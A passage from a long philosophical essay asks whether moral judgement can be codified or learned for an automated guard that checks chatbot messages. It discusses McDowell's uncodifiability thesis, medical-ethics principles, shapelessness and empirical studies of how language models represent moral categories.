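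Exact matching penalizes long policies heavily, because a mistake about one rule makes the whole answer wrong. If a guard judges each rule correctly with probability *a*, and its mistakes are independent, it matches a policy of *n* rules with probability *aⁿ*. GPT-5.5's 54.0% on separate rules corresponds to judging about 96% of individual rules correctly. At that accuracy, it would match about 33% of the second set of policies, which average 28.7 rules, and it actually matched 35.3%. The greater length of these policies could therefore account for its entire fall in score. The same calculation predicts 18% for the dedicated guard, but it scored only 2.0%, so the exceptions and conditions themselves lowered its score substantially. These estimates are rough, since mistakes are unlikely to be independent and policies vary in length.

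The errors clustered at exceptions, as hedged generalism predicts. Exceptions made up about 19% of the rules in the second kind of policy, but were the largest source of errors for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, even though other details showed that the exception did not apply.

In the results for one rule at a time, the dedicated guard's exact matches rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the researchers placed the relevant exceptions beside each rule. That was nearly as high as its score on separate rules in the same version of the test. The guard could apply most of the exceptions but had trouble working out which rules they applied to, so stating an exception somewhere in a long document was not enough. In this version, the researchers had already matched the exceptions to the rules, which an organisation would have to do for itself.

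More reasoning also helped most where rules interacted. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to think barely changed its lenient score on separate rules, but raised it by 5.5 points on exceptions and conditions and 14.5 points on invented frameworks. Zhang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample of 900 cases inside Claude Code, software that lets the model work through a task in steps. Its exact matches rose from 33.3% to 41.1% on exceptions and conditions, but only from 58.3% to 58.6% on separate rules.

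The scores on invented frameworks are harder to interpret. If GPT-5.5 had judged individual rules as accurately as before, it would have matched about 28% of these policies, but it matched 12.9%. Unfamiliar vocabulary probably explains some of this. In one case, GPT-5.5 handled a condition correctly in ordinary language and failed when the same condition appeared in invented terms. But the third set of policies also contained more exceptions and conditions than the second, and a different AI model wrote it, so vocabulary may not be the only cause. Most organisations write in familiar terms, so their guards would have an easier task. Still, the low scores suggest that guards following an ordinary policy depend partly on what they already know about its subject.

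The test also has no human score for comparison. AI models wrote the conversations and policies, and other AI models decided by majority vote which rules the chatbot had broken. Human experts agreed with more than 90% of the decisions they sampled, and the researchers removed the cases that the experts disputed or found ambiguous. If 1% of the remaining labels were wrong, exact matching would give a perfect reader a score of only about 85% on policies with separate rules and 72% on those with invented frameworks. Stronger models have appeared since the test, so it is better evidence of where guards make mistakes than of how many today's best models would make.

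The written policy also determined which answers counted as correct, so a guard scored well by applying the stated exceptions, whether or not they were the right ones. If a hospital's policy allowed disclosure with consent but didn't cover sedated patients, a guard could follow the policy perfectly and still pass the message about Maria.

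## The argument that no set of rules is enough

The hospital could close that gap by adding a clause about sedation. Then a patient might consent only because her brother is standing by the bed, and the hospital would need another clause. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argues that adding rules would never be enough. He holds that nobody can turn a good person's view of how to live into rules that give the right answer when applied mechanically. Philosophers call this the uncodifiability thesis.

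### McDowell's argument

The argument has seven steps:

1. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason. Virtue is a reliable sensitivity to what situations require.
2. Sparing someone's feelings sometimes conflicts with respecting someone else's rights, and a kind person must be able to tell which matters more in the case at hand. The virtues are therefore parts of a single sensitivity.
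3. If this sensitivity consisted of knowing rules, each right verdict would follow from a rule and the facts of the case.
4. However carefully someone writes the rules, a case will eventually arise in which applying them mechanically gives an answer that the writer can see is wrong.
5. People are tempted to reply that there must be a rule all the same, because otherwise a good person's judgements would not be consistent from case to case.
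6. Wittgenstein's example of a number series shows that even in arithmetic, consistency does not come from a rule that runs in the mind like a machine.
7. Going on correctly depends on sharing with other people a sense of which things are alike. A good person's judgements can therefore be consistent and correct although no rule captures them.

McDowell gives the example of someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Concern for friends explains the act, but it would explain it just as well if the person ought to have been somewhere else. The act is virtuous because the person saw that, of all the facts that might have mattered, the friend's trouble was the one that did. A ranking of concerns could replace this perception only if it were right for every situation, and McDowell thinks nobody can write such a ranking in advance. He also denies that a virtuous person always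 weighs reasons against each other. When courage requires facing a danger, the courageous person does not count the danger as even a weak reason to run away.

The claim that every set of rules will eventually fail does not depend on people changing their minds. Someone who writes "keep medical news private unless the patient consents" and then hears about the sedated patient has not adopted a new value. If asked a year earlier, they would have said that a sedated patient's consent doesn't count, but the rule did not express everything they thought.

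In Wittgenstein's example, a pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8, up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that this is the same thing as before. The numbers up to 1000 fit "add 2", but they also fit "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". If the pupil says "I'm adding 2 each time", that doesn't show which rule the pupil is following either, because the pupil may understand those words in the same odd way.

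McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that people who understand "add 2" will write 1002 after 1000, but that our confidence rests on what people share, including their interests, their sense of humour and their sense of what resembles what. He borrows the philosopher Stanley Cavell's phrase for all this, "the whirl of organism". We tend to imagine that a mental mechanism guarantees the right continuation. McDowell objects that our evidence for the mechanism is the finite stretch of behaviour we have already seen, so assuming it gives us no further reason to expect 1002. He thinks people find it dizzying that nothing firmer supports their practices, and he calls the idea of rules that keep us on track by themselves a "consoling myth".

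The same reasoning applies to moral disagreements that argument fails to settle. Suppose two mourners disagree about whether a joke at a funeral was cruel, and one finally says, "Don't you see?" According to McDowell, their impasse does not show that the question has no right answer. The mourner can still describe the joke differently or explain the point of calling something cruel. These are real arguments, although they don't compel agreement as a proof does.

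### Aristotle on exactness and equity

McDowell takes the thesis from Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle warns against expecting the same precision in every subject. He says it is as foolish to demand proofs from an orator as to accept merely probable reasoning from a mathematician. Wealth and courage are good, but each has ruined some people, so general statements about them are true only for the most part.

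Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* applies this argument to law. Laws have to be universal, and on some matters no universal statement is correct, so lawmakers settle for what is usually right. When a case arises that they did not foresee, a fair-minded judge decides it as the lawmakers would have if they had been present. Aristotle calls this equity, "a correction of law where it is defective owing to its universality". He compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bends to fit the stone.

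Equity therefore corrects a verdict that the law has already produced. But in Aristotle's account, rules produce the verdict and a person with judgement corrects it. A corrector built out of rules reverses this, so fixed rules may end up correcting someone who had already used good judgement.

Aristotle also says that the judge's correction is what the lawmakers would have put into the law if they had known of the case. On this view, they might be able to add each correction as a new clause and eventually complete the law. He doubts that they could do so everywhere, because he thinks some matters call for a separate decree. Scholars disagree about whether he was a particularist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

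### Three versions of the thesis

Thériault (2020), in *Particularism and Generalism Revisited*, asks whether principles can codify morality in "finite and manageable terms". A set of rules could be finite without being manageable, and even a short set might take judgement to apply. The uncodifiability thesis can therefore mean any of three things:

- **No finite rules:** no finite set of rules gives the right verdict in every case.
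- **No manageable rules:** a finite set does, but it is too long for people to write, learn or check.
- **No rules without judgement:** any finite set that gives the right verdicts uses terms that take moral judgement to apply.

"Do the right thing" is a finite and very short set of rules that never gives a wrong verdict. It disproves the first two versions as they stand, but a program could not apply it without already having a way to identify the right thing. A corrector that applies rules mechanically can work only if the third version is false, meaning that there are rules that give the right verdicts and that a program can follow without moral judgement.

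A program can handle a longer list than a person can, up to a point. A computer could easily store a verdict for each of the million or so combinations of 20 yes-or-no facts, though someone would have to supply the verdicts. But 300 such facts can combine in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could store that list, so the builder would have to find a pattern that shortens it.

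McDowell denies only that ethics can be codified in exhaustive principles from which verdicts follow by deduction, as Sukristiono (2025) points out in *Debunking Moral Generalism*. Ross's duties and hedged principles are not of this kind, so they could be true even if McDowell is right. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, reports a similar defence by Onora O'Neill and Roger Crisp, who hold that all principles are somewhat indeterminate and that Kantians and utilitarians can accept this because people use judgement to apply them. This defence may save the theories, but it doesn't help someone building a corrector that has no judgement.

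A builder might also accept a corrector that is usually right. McDowell argues that wrong answers will occur, but does not say how often.

### Whether complicated rules could succeed

The rules that people have seen fail are mostly short. In spelling, "I before E except after C" has many exceptions, but a large dictionary gives the spelling of nearly every English word. According to Furlan, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that particularists have refuted only simple generalizations, and that their evidence shows the limits of the people who write the rules. Martha Nussbaum similarly suggests that the trouble with rules is that they are too general, not that they are universal. A rule can apply to everyone and still be very detailed.

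Furlan replies that non-moral facts can combine in infinitely many ways, so no finite set of principles could capture them all. This does not follow, because a finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as "add 2" does for numbers. The argument works only if the combinations affect moral verdicts too irregularly for any finite rule to describe. Furlan appeals to holism here, but holism allows the effects of context to follow rules, as they do in the principle about pleasure and malice.

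McDowell has a better reply, which is that if nobody has ever produced an adequate code, believers in one need some other reason to think it exists. Their usual reason is that consistent judgement must rest on a rule, and the number series example undermines that assumption. Still, removing a reason for believing in a code doesn't show that there isn't one. McDowell's case against a code rests mainly on his view that a complete one is plainly implausible, and on Aristotle's view that even the best generalizations about conduct hold only for the most part.

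In *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, Wallace (1991) finds McDowell's objections to principle-based theories unconvincing and thinks it is too early to abandon such theories. Wallace thinks the most promising way to develop McDowell's alternative is to treat moral judgement as a form of connoisseurship. A wine taster may reliably recognize a good vintage without a formula for it. If moral judgement is like that, a builder would do better to train a corrector's judgement than to give it more rules.

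### Arithmetic and chess

The argument from the number series may seem too strong, because if it showed that rules aren't enough for ethics, it would show the same for chess and arithmetic. A chess player's past moves also fit strange rules that would permit an illegal move next time, yet computers play chess legally and calculators add correctly.

McDowell accepts that arithmetic depends on a shared outlook as much as ethics does. He uses the example of a number series to answer people who think a judgement can't be rational without a rule behind it. If even arithmetic relies on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, ethical judgements can rely on one openly and still be rational. He doesn't use the series to show that ethics is uncodifiable. It couldn't show that, because he accepts that people can state the rule for a series and derive the next number from it with the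 force of a proof.

A calculator prints 1002 without sharing anyone's outlook, but the people who check it rely on a shared outlook when they agree that 1002 is right. McDowell notes that mathematics has no hard cases of the kind found in ethics, where people may still disagree after every argument has been made. Engineers can therefore test a calculator against undisputed answers, but testers who see a corrector block the message to Maria's colleague may disagree about whether it made a mistake.

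Furlan also uses Wittgenstein to argue that ethics can be rational even if it can't be codified, because all human practices, including mathematics and science, depend on skills that no set of rules fully captures. But engineers can codify arithmetic well enough to automate it, so people can automate a practice even though it rests on shared understanding. Whether they can automate ethics depends on whether it has an adequate formula, as addition does, and the number series example doesn't settle that.

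### Rules that name virtues

Some defenders of virtue offer rules of their own. Rosalind Hursthouse proposes "v-rules", which tell people to do what is honest or kind and avoid what is dishonest or unkind. In *A Particularist but Codifiable Virtue Ethics*, Christine Swanton argues that such rules codify virtue ethics, even though a reason such as "it is kind" can sometimes count against an act. Sandis (2021), in *Virtue Ethics and Particularism*, separates rules about character from rules about acts. He accepts instructions such as "be kind" but denies that kindness must always count in an act's favour.

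These rules form a short list, so they answer the claim that ethics can't have one, but they don't answer the third version of the thesis. McDowell anticipates this in a note, saying that if general considerations support a universal formula, its terms will themselves give rise to hard cases. "Do what is kind" requires the assistant to be kind to the doctor's patient and to Maria, but doesn't settle what that involves when one needs information that the other wants kept private.

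Swanton's and Sandis's versions leave even more to judgement. If kindness does not always favour an act, a corrector that could detect kindness perfectly would still have to work out whether it counted for or against the act.

In *Virtues and rules*, Chappell thinks that critics of rules usually have only one kind in mind. Rules can be positive or negative, absolute or open to exceptions, and vague or specific. They can state what is right, good or merely permissible. Some have content, such as "do not steal", while "do the right thing" has almost none. Some explain why an act was right, and others help people decide what to do. Following a rule looks mechanical only when the rule is a specific, absolute command that people use both to decide what to do and to justify what they did. Chappell's example of this is someone who insists on paying a library fine when obviously nobody minds.

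Even then, rigid obedience can be admirable. The Roman general Regulus swore to his Carthaginian captors that he would either persuade Rome to accept their treaty or return to die. He did not try to persuade Rome, and he went back to be tortured to death. Most commentators have admired him for it.

Chappell adds that virtues differ in how much they rely on rules. Justice largely involves working out what follows from rules, while love depends on them less. If so, it may be possible to codify ethics in some areas but not in others. A builder could expect written rules to work better for deciding who is owed a refund than for deciding how to write to a customer whose husband has died.

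### The four principles of medical ethics

Medical ethicists have proposed something close to a portable set of rules. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles for doctors and researchers: respect people's autonomy, do good (beneficence), avoid harm (non-maleficence) and be just. The medical ethicist Raanan Gillon called these principles "moral nucleotides" and claimed that, alone or in combination, they could explain and justify all the norms of health care ethics. He suspected that the same was true of ethics in general.

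The principles can conflict. When the doctor rings about Maria's flatmate, respect for autonomy supports staying silent, as Maria asked, and beneficence supports speaking. Beauchamp and Childress at first relied on balancing, which means judging which principle carries more weight in each case. The philosopher Henry Richardson objected that such judgements are arbitrary and lack a rational basis. Balancing also provides no procedure that a program could follow.

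Other writers ranked the principles. Tristram Engelhardt, for example, put autonomy above beneficence, so people must satisfy autonomy completely before they consider doing good. A program could follow that ranking, but when the doctor rang, it would keep Maria's secret and let her flatmate die.

Richardson instead proposes specification, which means adding detail to a principle until people can see what it requires. He sets three conditions. Anything that satisfies the new norm, read as absolute, must also satisfy the old one. The new norm must add substance, such as who, when, why or by what means, and not just an exception. The additions must also be relevant to the original norm. In Furlan's example, "respect autonomy" becomes a requirement that doctors follow the instructions patients left while competent, once those patients can no longer decide for themselves. Beauchamp and Childress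 adopted the method in later editions, though they still use balancing where conflicts remain.

In Maria's case, "respect autonomy" could become "respect people's autonomy by letting them decide which colleagues learn about their health". Beneficence could become "help people by giving doctors the facts they need to save a life". The doctor isn't a colleague, so the norms no longer conflict and the assistant can speak to the doctor.

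This apparent solution depends on someone having chosen the word "colleagues"; had they written "people", the conflict would have remained. They probably chose the narrower word because they had already decided that the flatmate's life mattered more than Maria's request for silence. The critics Furlan discusses make the general objection that specification depends on earlier decisions about which principle should give way. Furlan adds that Richardson wants a specified norm both to preserve the original and to change it. Maria asked for silence towards everyone, and it is hard to say that the new norm preserves respect for her autonomy when it leaves out part of what she asked for.

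Furlan also argues that full specification would defeat its own purpose. The rules would multiply until they resembled the US tax code, which Furlan puts at 70,000 pages, and people could no longer learn them or use them to explain their decisions. New specifications would conflict with each other and need further specifications. People would also need rules for applying the rules, and then rules for applying those. Furlan sees no natural place for this process to stop before there is a separate principle for every situation.

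The comparison with the tax code is a stronger argument against rules for people than against rules for machines, since accountants already use software to apply much of the code. Programs also do not need an endless series of rules for applying rules, because at some point they carry out an instruction. But that instruction may not do what its writer meant in a case the writer never imagined.

The point about conflicts is more serious for a builder, but Furlan does not show that each round of specification must produce as many new conflicts as it removes. Conflicts might become rarer with every round, and a builder could check by counting them.

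### Whether people's principles predict their decisions

A builder might try to avoid specification by asking people how much each principle matters to them and giving the corrector their average weights. In *The four principles*, Page (2012) tested whether such weights predict what people think about actual cases. She added confidentiality and truth-telling to the four principles and asked 94 first-year psychology students in Australia to compare every pair of the six. From each student's answers, she calculated a set of weights.

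On average, avoiding harm received a weight of 0.25, truth-telling 0.12, and the others 0.15 or 0.16. The students also judged four medical dilemmas, including a blood transfusion for a child of Jehovah's Witnesses and a patient's wish to die. For each, they rated how ethical the action was and said whether they would do the same.

None of the weights correlated significantly with students' ratings of the actions or with what students said they would do. The strongest correlation with an ethical rating was −0.17, between the weight given to truth-telling and the rating in a case about fertility treatment. In the dilemma about a doctor's own confidentiality, the correlation between the weight students gave to confidentiality and their judgement was just 0.07.

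The study's sample of 94 is small and could easily miss a weak relationship. The students' comparisons were also inconsistent, with an average inconsistency score of 0.32, when the method's inventor recommends at most 0.10. Leaving out the least consistent students did not change the average weights, but noisy weights make any real relationship harder to detect. Page also mentions that the weights varied little between students and that the conflicts in the dilemmas may not have been clear enough. The participants were students rather than clinicians with experience of such cases.

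Page suggests that the details of a case may change how much each principle matters to people. She discusses an earlier study, which found that Israeli social workers gave their principles different weight in different cases. A holist would expect this, but so would someone who thinks that people apply fixed principles badly. Either way, if a hospital surveyed its staff about the four principles and built the average weights into a corrector, it would have little reason to expect the corrector to decide cases as the staff do.

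### Counting new exceptions

If McDowell is right, people who keep correcting a set of rules will never run out of new exceptions. Suppose reviewers check a corrector's verdicts on 1,000 cases, add a clause for each new kind of exception, and then check another 1,000. Here are two invented records:

| | First 1,000 cases | Second 1,000 | Third 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 50 | 25 | 12 |
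| Record B | 50 | 48 | 51 |

In Record A, the number of new exceptions halves each time. If that continues, the full list will contain about 100 exceptions, and the reviewers have already found 87. In Record B, 149 new clauses have made no visible difference. We would expect this if the exceptions never ran out, but also if the list were finite and very long.

Imagine a list of *N* exceptions, each of which has the same chance *r* of turning up at least once in 1,000 cases. The expected number of new exceptions in the *k*th batch is

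*N* · *r* · (1 − *r*)^(*k* − 1).

With 100 exceptions and *r* = 0.5, the first three batches give 50, 25 and 12.5 new exceptions, which matches Record A. With 100,000 exceptions and *r* = 0.0005, the first batch gives 50 and the next two give just under 50 each. In this second case, the reviewers would have to check about 1.4 million cases before the rate of new exceptions fell by half.

Even a list of 1,000 exceptions could produce Record B. With *r* = 0.05, the expected numbers for the three batches are 50, 47.5 and about 45, and chance typically moves such counts up or down by about 7. Three batches are therefore too few to distinguish a list that a small team could finish from one that nobody could finish.

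Record A doesn't refute McDowell either. A few common exceptions may account for the early fall, after which rare ones could keep appearing forever in one or two of every 1,000 cases. The uncodifiability thesis would then be true, but many builders would still be satisfied with the corrector.

The counts also depend on the reviewers, who must distinguish a new exception from a mistake in applying an old rule and from a change in their own views. If reviewers become stricter about privacy from one batch to the next, they will record exceptions where they would once have accepted the verdict as correct.

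A falling count also covers only the kinds of cases the reviewers have seen. To find out whether the rules work elsewhere, the builder has to move the corrector to a new setting and keep counting. If the count has fallen to 12 in an office, and goes back up to 50 over the first 1,000 cases at a hospice, much of what the reviewers wrote down applied only to offices.

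## Whether the pattern can be learned from cases

The reviewers could record their verdicts instead of writing a clause for every new exception. A builder would then train the corrector on thousands of messages marked "send" or "block", and nobody would have to say what the blocked ones have in common. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 48 machines designed to take ethics into account and describes learning from examples as a "bottom-up" approach, in contrast to "top-down" approaches that start from a theory. Training works only if some pattern in the old messages also holds in new ones.

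### Two readings of shapelessness

McDowell gave a reason to doubt this in 1981. Supervenience guarantees that two acts alike in every non-moral respect are alike morally, but cruel acts may still have no non-moral feature in common. A list of cruel acts, described without moral words, might include laughing at a stammer, leaving a letter unanswered and sending a birthday card. Someone who didn't understand cruelty might not know how to continue it. In a passage that Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, McDowell says that seeing why such things belong together "may essentially require understanding the supervening term", which here is "cruel". Philosophers call a moral concept shapeless if its instances share nothing that people can state in non-moral terms.

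On a weak reading, the claim is about meaning. A person can understand "cruel" without having a non-moral description that fits all cruel acts, because the word's meaning doesn't contain one, though such a description might still exist. Väyrynen gives the example of a crude hedonism on which "good" doesn't mean "pleasant", but all and only pleasant things turn out to be good. People would have to discover this by working out what is good, not just by knowing the language.

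On the strong reading, no non-moral similarity unites cruel acts and sets them apart from other acts, so even a complete and correct theory of cruelty would not contain one.

A learning program doesn't need the pattern to be part of a word's meaning, so only the strong reading is a problem for a trained corrector. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong reading in the literature. McDowell claims only to remove a "prejudice" against it. The boldest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone defend outright is that it is true for all we know, and he points out that it may equally be false.

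The strong reading also doesn't follow from the fact that people can't describe the pattern. A pattern might be too complicated to put into words, or even to think about, and still exist. This matters to a builder because software can already recognize a person's face from features that her own family could not list.

Väyrynen also doubts that only ethical concepts are shapeless. Pain may have no shape in purely physical terms, since very different bodies might be capable of it, and this has no dramatic consequences in the philosophy of mind. Yet animals in pain tend to guard an injury and avoid whatever caused it, so a concept that has no shape in one vocabulary can have one in another. Whether a corrector can learn to recognize cruelty may therefore depend on the vocabulary people use to describe the cases.

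### The argument from learning moral words

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue against strong shapelessness from the way people learn moral words. A child hears adults call a finite number of acts right or wrong, then applies the words to new acts and mostly agrees with other speakers. If right acts had no descriptive feature or pattern in common, the early examples would give no guidance about later ones, and this agreement would be a coincidence. They conclude that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

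Suppose 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, which allows about 1.07 billion situations. A learner who knows the verdicts on 1.7 million of them has covered less than 0.2%. If the verdicts followed no pattern in the 30 facts, the learner could only guess at the rest. When half the correct verdicts are "send" and half are "block", the chance of guessing at least 80 out of 100 correctly is less than one in a billion. A learner who gets 80 out of 100 new cases right has therefore found some pattern.

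Jackson, Pettit and Smith also point out that comparing cases is central to moral argument. Someone might say, for example, that telling the manager about Maria is no different from reading out her diary. Such comparisons would be pointless if descriptive similarities had no bearing on moral ones.

The main particularist reply is that right acts have something in common, but only people who share a certain evaluative outlook can see it. Cruel acts, for example, have their cruelty in common. Adults teach children to see cruelty by raising them to care about the things that make it matter, and the children can then recognize it in new cases, such as a cruel birthday card.

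This reply doesn't explain how the child gets from sights and sounds to verdicts. Something in the child's brain makes that step, so cruel acts must at least share the power to produce a certain response in people with our upbringing. McDowell can accept this, because this pattern consists in our responses, so people could not pick it out independently of our outlook. But a corrector would then have to learn how people respond to cruel acts, as well as what the acts are like.

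Particularists can also deny that all cases share a single pattern. Some critics of McKeever and Ridge suggest that moral wisdom is a skill that can fail in completely new situations. Such a skill would still explain how a child extends "right" to new acts, and how a learner judges 80 out of 100 cases correctly, without any similarity that unites all right acts. The 80 successes show only that cases of the sort tested share a pattern.

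Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that shapelessness violates the platitude that whether a word applies to something depends on what that thing is like. Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012) offers a limited defence of particularism against this charge. A particularist can accept the platitude about each act taken singly, since one act may be right because it keeps a promise and another because it breaks one.

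Particularists say that good people simply see what to do. Generalists can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that speakers also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules. Seeing the answer at once therefore doesn't show whether there is a hidden pattern.

### Going from case to case without a rule

In 2005, the philosopher Gilbert Harman asked whether someone can be justified in a moral judgement about a particular case without first accepting an exceptionless general principle, even one they couldn't express. His answer drew on transduction, a method from machine learning theory in which a learner goes directly from old cases to new ones without first inferring a general rule. Learning theorists have shown that transduction can work better than finding a rule and then applying it, so Harman concluded that it can be a reasonable way to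 form judgements, including moral ones.

As a simplified example, suppose an office scores callers from 0 to 10 by how distant they are from Maria's team. It was right to give the message to a caller who scored 2 and wrong to give it to one who scored 8. Four more people call, with scores of 2.7, 3.5, 4.4 and 5.3.

A learner that fits a general rule might put the cut-off halfway between the two old cases, at 5, and block the message to the caller at 5.3. A transductive learner groups the old and new callers together and divides them at the widest gap, between 5.3 and 8. It passes the message to all four. Its result doesn't cover anyone else, and if more people call tomorrow, it has to be run again.

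This gives particularists a respectable way to reach a verdict without relying on a principle, which they need, but it doesn't show that ethics lacks a pattern. Dividing callers at the widest gap works only if callers who are close together on the scale deserve the same treatment, and someone had to choose the scale. If what matters is whether Maria has agreed to let a caller know, the office has been measuring the wrong thing.

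Transduction would also make an odd corrector. If the caller at 5.3 had been the only one to ring that day, the widest gap would have been between 2 and 5.3, and the learner would have blocked the message. The caller's answer would depend on who else rang, although nothing about the caller or Maria had changed. Harman left open whether people reason transductively, which he considered a difficult empirical question.

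### Guarini's network and Delphi

Neural networks are programs that turn inputs into outputs through layers of adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes until the outputs match the examples. Dancy suggested in 1999 that such networks might show how moral learning is possible without rules. According to Graff (2024), Marcello Guarini followed this up in 2006 by training a network on 60 college students' moral intuitions about a set of cases. The network extended what it had learned to new cases with some accuracy.

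Delphi later applied the same idea to 1.7 million everyday judgements, and learned to judge coffee fine for a colleague but not for a toddler. With so many examples, it could respond to details that a small set of cases would not cover.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi's builders were aiming at normative ethics (what people ought to do) but used a method that learns descriptive ethics (what people think they ought to do), as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*. The two differ whenever the people who supply the judgements are wrong. If most of an office's reviewers see nothing wrong with telling managers about their staff's illnesses, a corrector that learns perfectly from them will approve the message to Maria's manager.

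The objection also limits what Delphi can contribute to the dispute over shapelessness. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument is about how people use the word "right", and a machine that predicts this use does suggest that it follows a pattern. But Delphi was given sentences that people had written. Someone who writes "ignoring a phone call from a friend" has already decided that the friendship is worth mentioning and the colour of the phone isn't. Many ordinary words, such as "betray", "steal" and "bully", also already sort acts along moral lines. McDowell's claim is about descriptions that neither pick out the morally relevant details nor use such words, so a model's success with ordinary sentences doesn't refute it.

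A builder may not mind if a corrector depends on sentences that pick out the relevant facts, as long as someone keeps writing them. But a corrector attached to an office's email has only the raw message and whatever records are available, with no one to select the relevant facts. Even when the facts are selected, the way they are presented can change the verdict. Four newer models changed nearly a quarter of their verdicts when researchers retold the same conflict from another point of view.

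### Whether a trained network is a codification

A finished network is a finite list of weights and instructions for doing arithmetic with them. A computer can follow those instructions without any moral judgement, so the network is as mechanical a set of rules as any McDowell had in mind. But nobody could use it as a handbook. Printed at 5,000 weights to a page, a model with 7 billion weights would fill 1.4 million pages, 20 times Furlan's figure for the US tax code.

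So training does not get around the uncodifiability thesis. If every finite set of rules, applied mechanically, eventually gives an answer that a good person can see is wrong, then so does every network with fixed weights. The network codifies its own verdicts, which are a codification of ethics only if they are correct. Retraining it on more examples is like adding clauses that nobody can read to a rulebook.

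A network that always gave the correct verdict would still not satisfy most generalists, who expect a principle to identify the features that explain the verdict. The network's weights might produce the verdict that the assistant shouldn't tell the manager about Maria, but they might not show that this is because she spoke in confidence.

Dancy can therefore welcome neural networks and still deny that morality depends on principles. But a generalist can reply that the network may contain a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral principles with the rule of logic that lets people infer *B* from *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". Grasping this rule can explain someone's success at logic, even though they never use it as a premise. Similarly, a network might behave as it does because its weights implement a principle about confidences. Researchers would have to examine the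 weights to find out.

The answer affects how a builder can fix a corrector that passes a message it should have blocked. If the corrector works from written defaults, the builder can find the missing one, such as the rule about consent under sedation, and predict which other cases adding it will affect. If the corrector is a network and nobody knows what its weights represent, the builder can only add similar cases, retrain it and test it again.

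### What trained models treat as alike

Liu and colleagues investigated what language models rely on when they extend moral examples to new cases. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In their data, throwing a child out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking cannabis both count as offences against authority, although hardly anything in their wording suggests that they belong together.

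The researchers trained BERT, a small, now old language model, to assign such cases to their categories. It did far better on the training examples than on new ones. They then simplified the task to two categories and raised the number of examples from 1,000 to 210,000. On a comparison task, judging whether a text's sentiment was positive or negative, accuracy on new examples rose towards 100%. Accuracy didn't improve on one of the two moral datasets and improved only slightly on the other.

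Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the statistics of words, which language models learn, and morality, which depends on what people mean and do in a situation. They argue that the moral task wasn't too hard, because in some versions the model soon got nearly all its training examples right. But a network can memorize examples even when their labels are arbitrary. If the people who labeled the cases often disagreed, even a model that understood every case would not have come close to 100% accuracy with more data.

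Their other experiment used two larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, which they trained to give judgements such as "You should". For each new case, they took a sample of training cases and ranked them by how similar the model's representations of them were to its representation of the new case, giving more weight to those it had learned well. For between 97.1% and 99.8% of new cases, the model was more likely to give the judgements attached to the closer half of the sample than those attached to the farther half.

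So these models' verdicts on new cases leaned towards their verdicts on similar old ones. People do this too, and so does any learner that generalizes smoothly. How well this works depends on which similarities the learner uses. A model that groups messages by topic might put the reply to Maria's colleague and the reply to her manager together, because both are about her stay in hospital.

Liu and colleagues tested this by counting how many of the ten most helpful training cases belonged to the same moral category as the new case. They conclude that the models were still relying on the meanings of words. But in the sentiment task, which has two possible answers, only about half of the ten shared the new example's label. Language models are good at judging sentiment, so a low score on this measure can't by itself show that a model has failed to learn the pattern.

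The models did better when the researchers trained them to name the moral category before judging. Mistral's score for how closely its wording matched the human answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.464 on one dataset and from 0.071 to 0.314 on the other. Telling a learner what kind of concern is at stake helps it give the expected answer, as when an adult explains to a child what was wrong with an act.

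### Moral categories before alignment training

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, which produces a base model, and then to follow instructions and behave acceptably. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (January 2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues asked whether the moral foundations are already distinct inside base models.

For each foundation, they gave a model about 200 short scenarios, such as violations of loyalty, and recorded its internal activity as a long list of numbers. They subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios from the average for these:

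*v* = mean(loyalty scenarios) − mean(contrasting scenarios).

The result, scaled to a standard length, is a direction in the space of the model's possible states. To score a new text, they measured how far the model's activity *h* lay along it:

score = *v* · *h*.

They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. If loyalty has a direction of its own, posts about loyalty should score higher than the comparison posts. This happened for all five foundations in all seven base models.

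The separation was often slight. The researchers report that in every case, a post about the relevant concern outscored a comparison post more than 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In the strongest case, sanctity in the model Qwen2.5-7B, the two groups were 0.71 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, about 69% of pairs would be ranked correctly. These figures come from whichever layer of the model separated the posts best.

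The evidence that the directions affect what models do is stronger. When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's activity along the direction for a moral foundation while it answered a moral questionnaire, its support for that foundation rose, and when they pushed the other way, it fell. The change was regular in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The categories existed before the second stage of training, which made some more distinct and others less so. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five became less distinct.

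These findings count against the idea that only someone brought up in a moral community could pick up moral categories at all, because a program trained to predict unlabelled text picked up traces of them. But the people who wrote the text shared an evaluative outlook, and the program may have learned the categories from how they wrote. Particularists who think moral patterns depend on human responses would expect a record of those responses to contain such patterns.

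The five foundations are also categories of concern, so a model may represent both replies about Maria as matters of loyalty without representing one as right and the other as wrong. A corrector needs that distinction, and Yu and colleagues did not look for it.

### Graff's argument from a shared form of life

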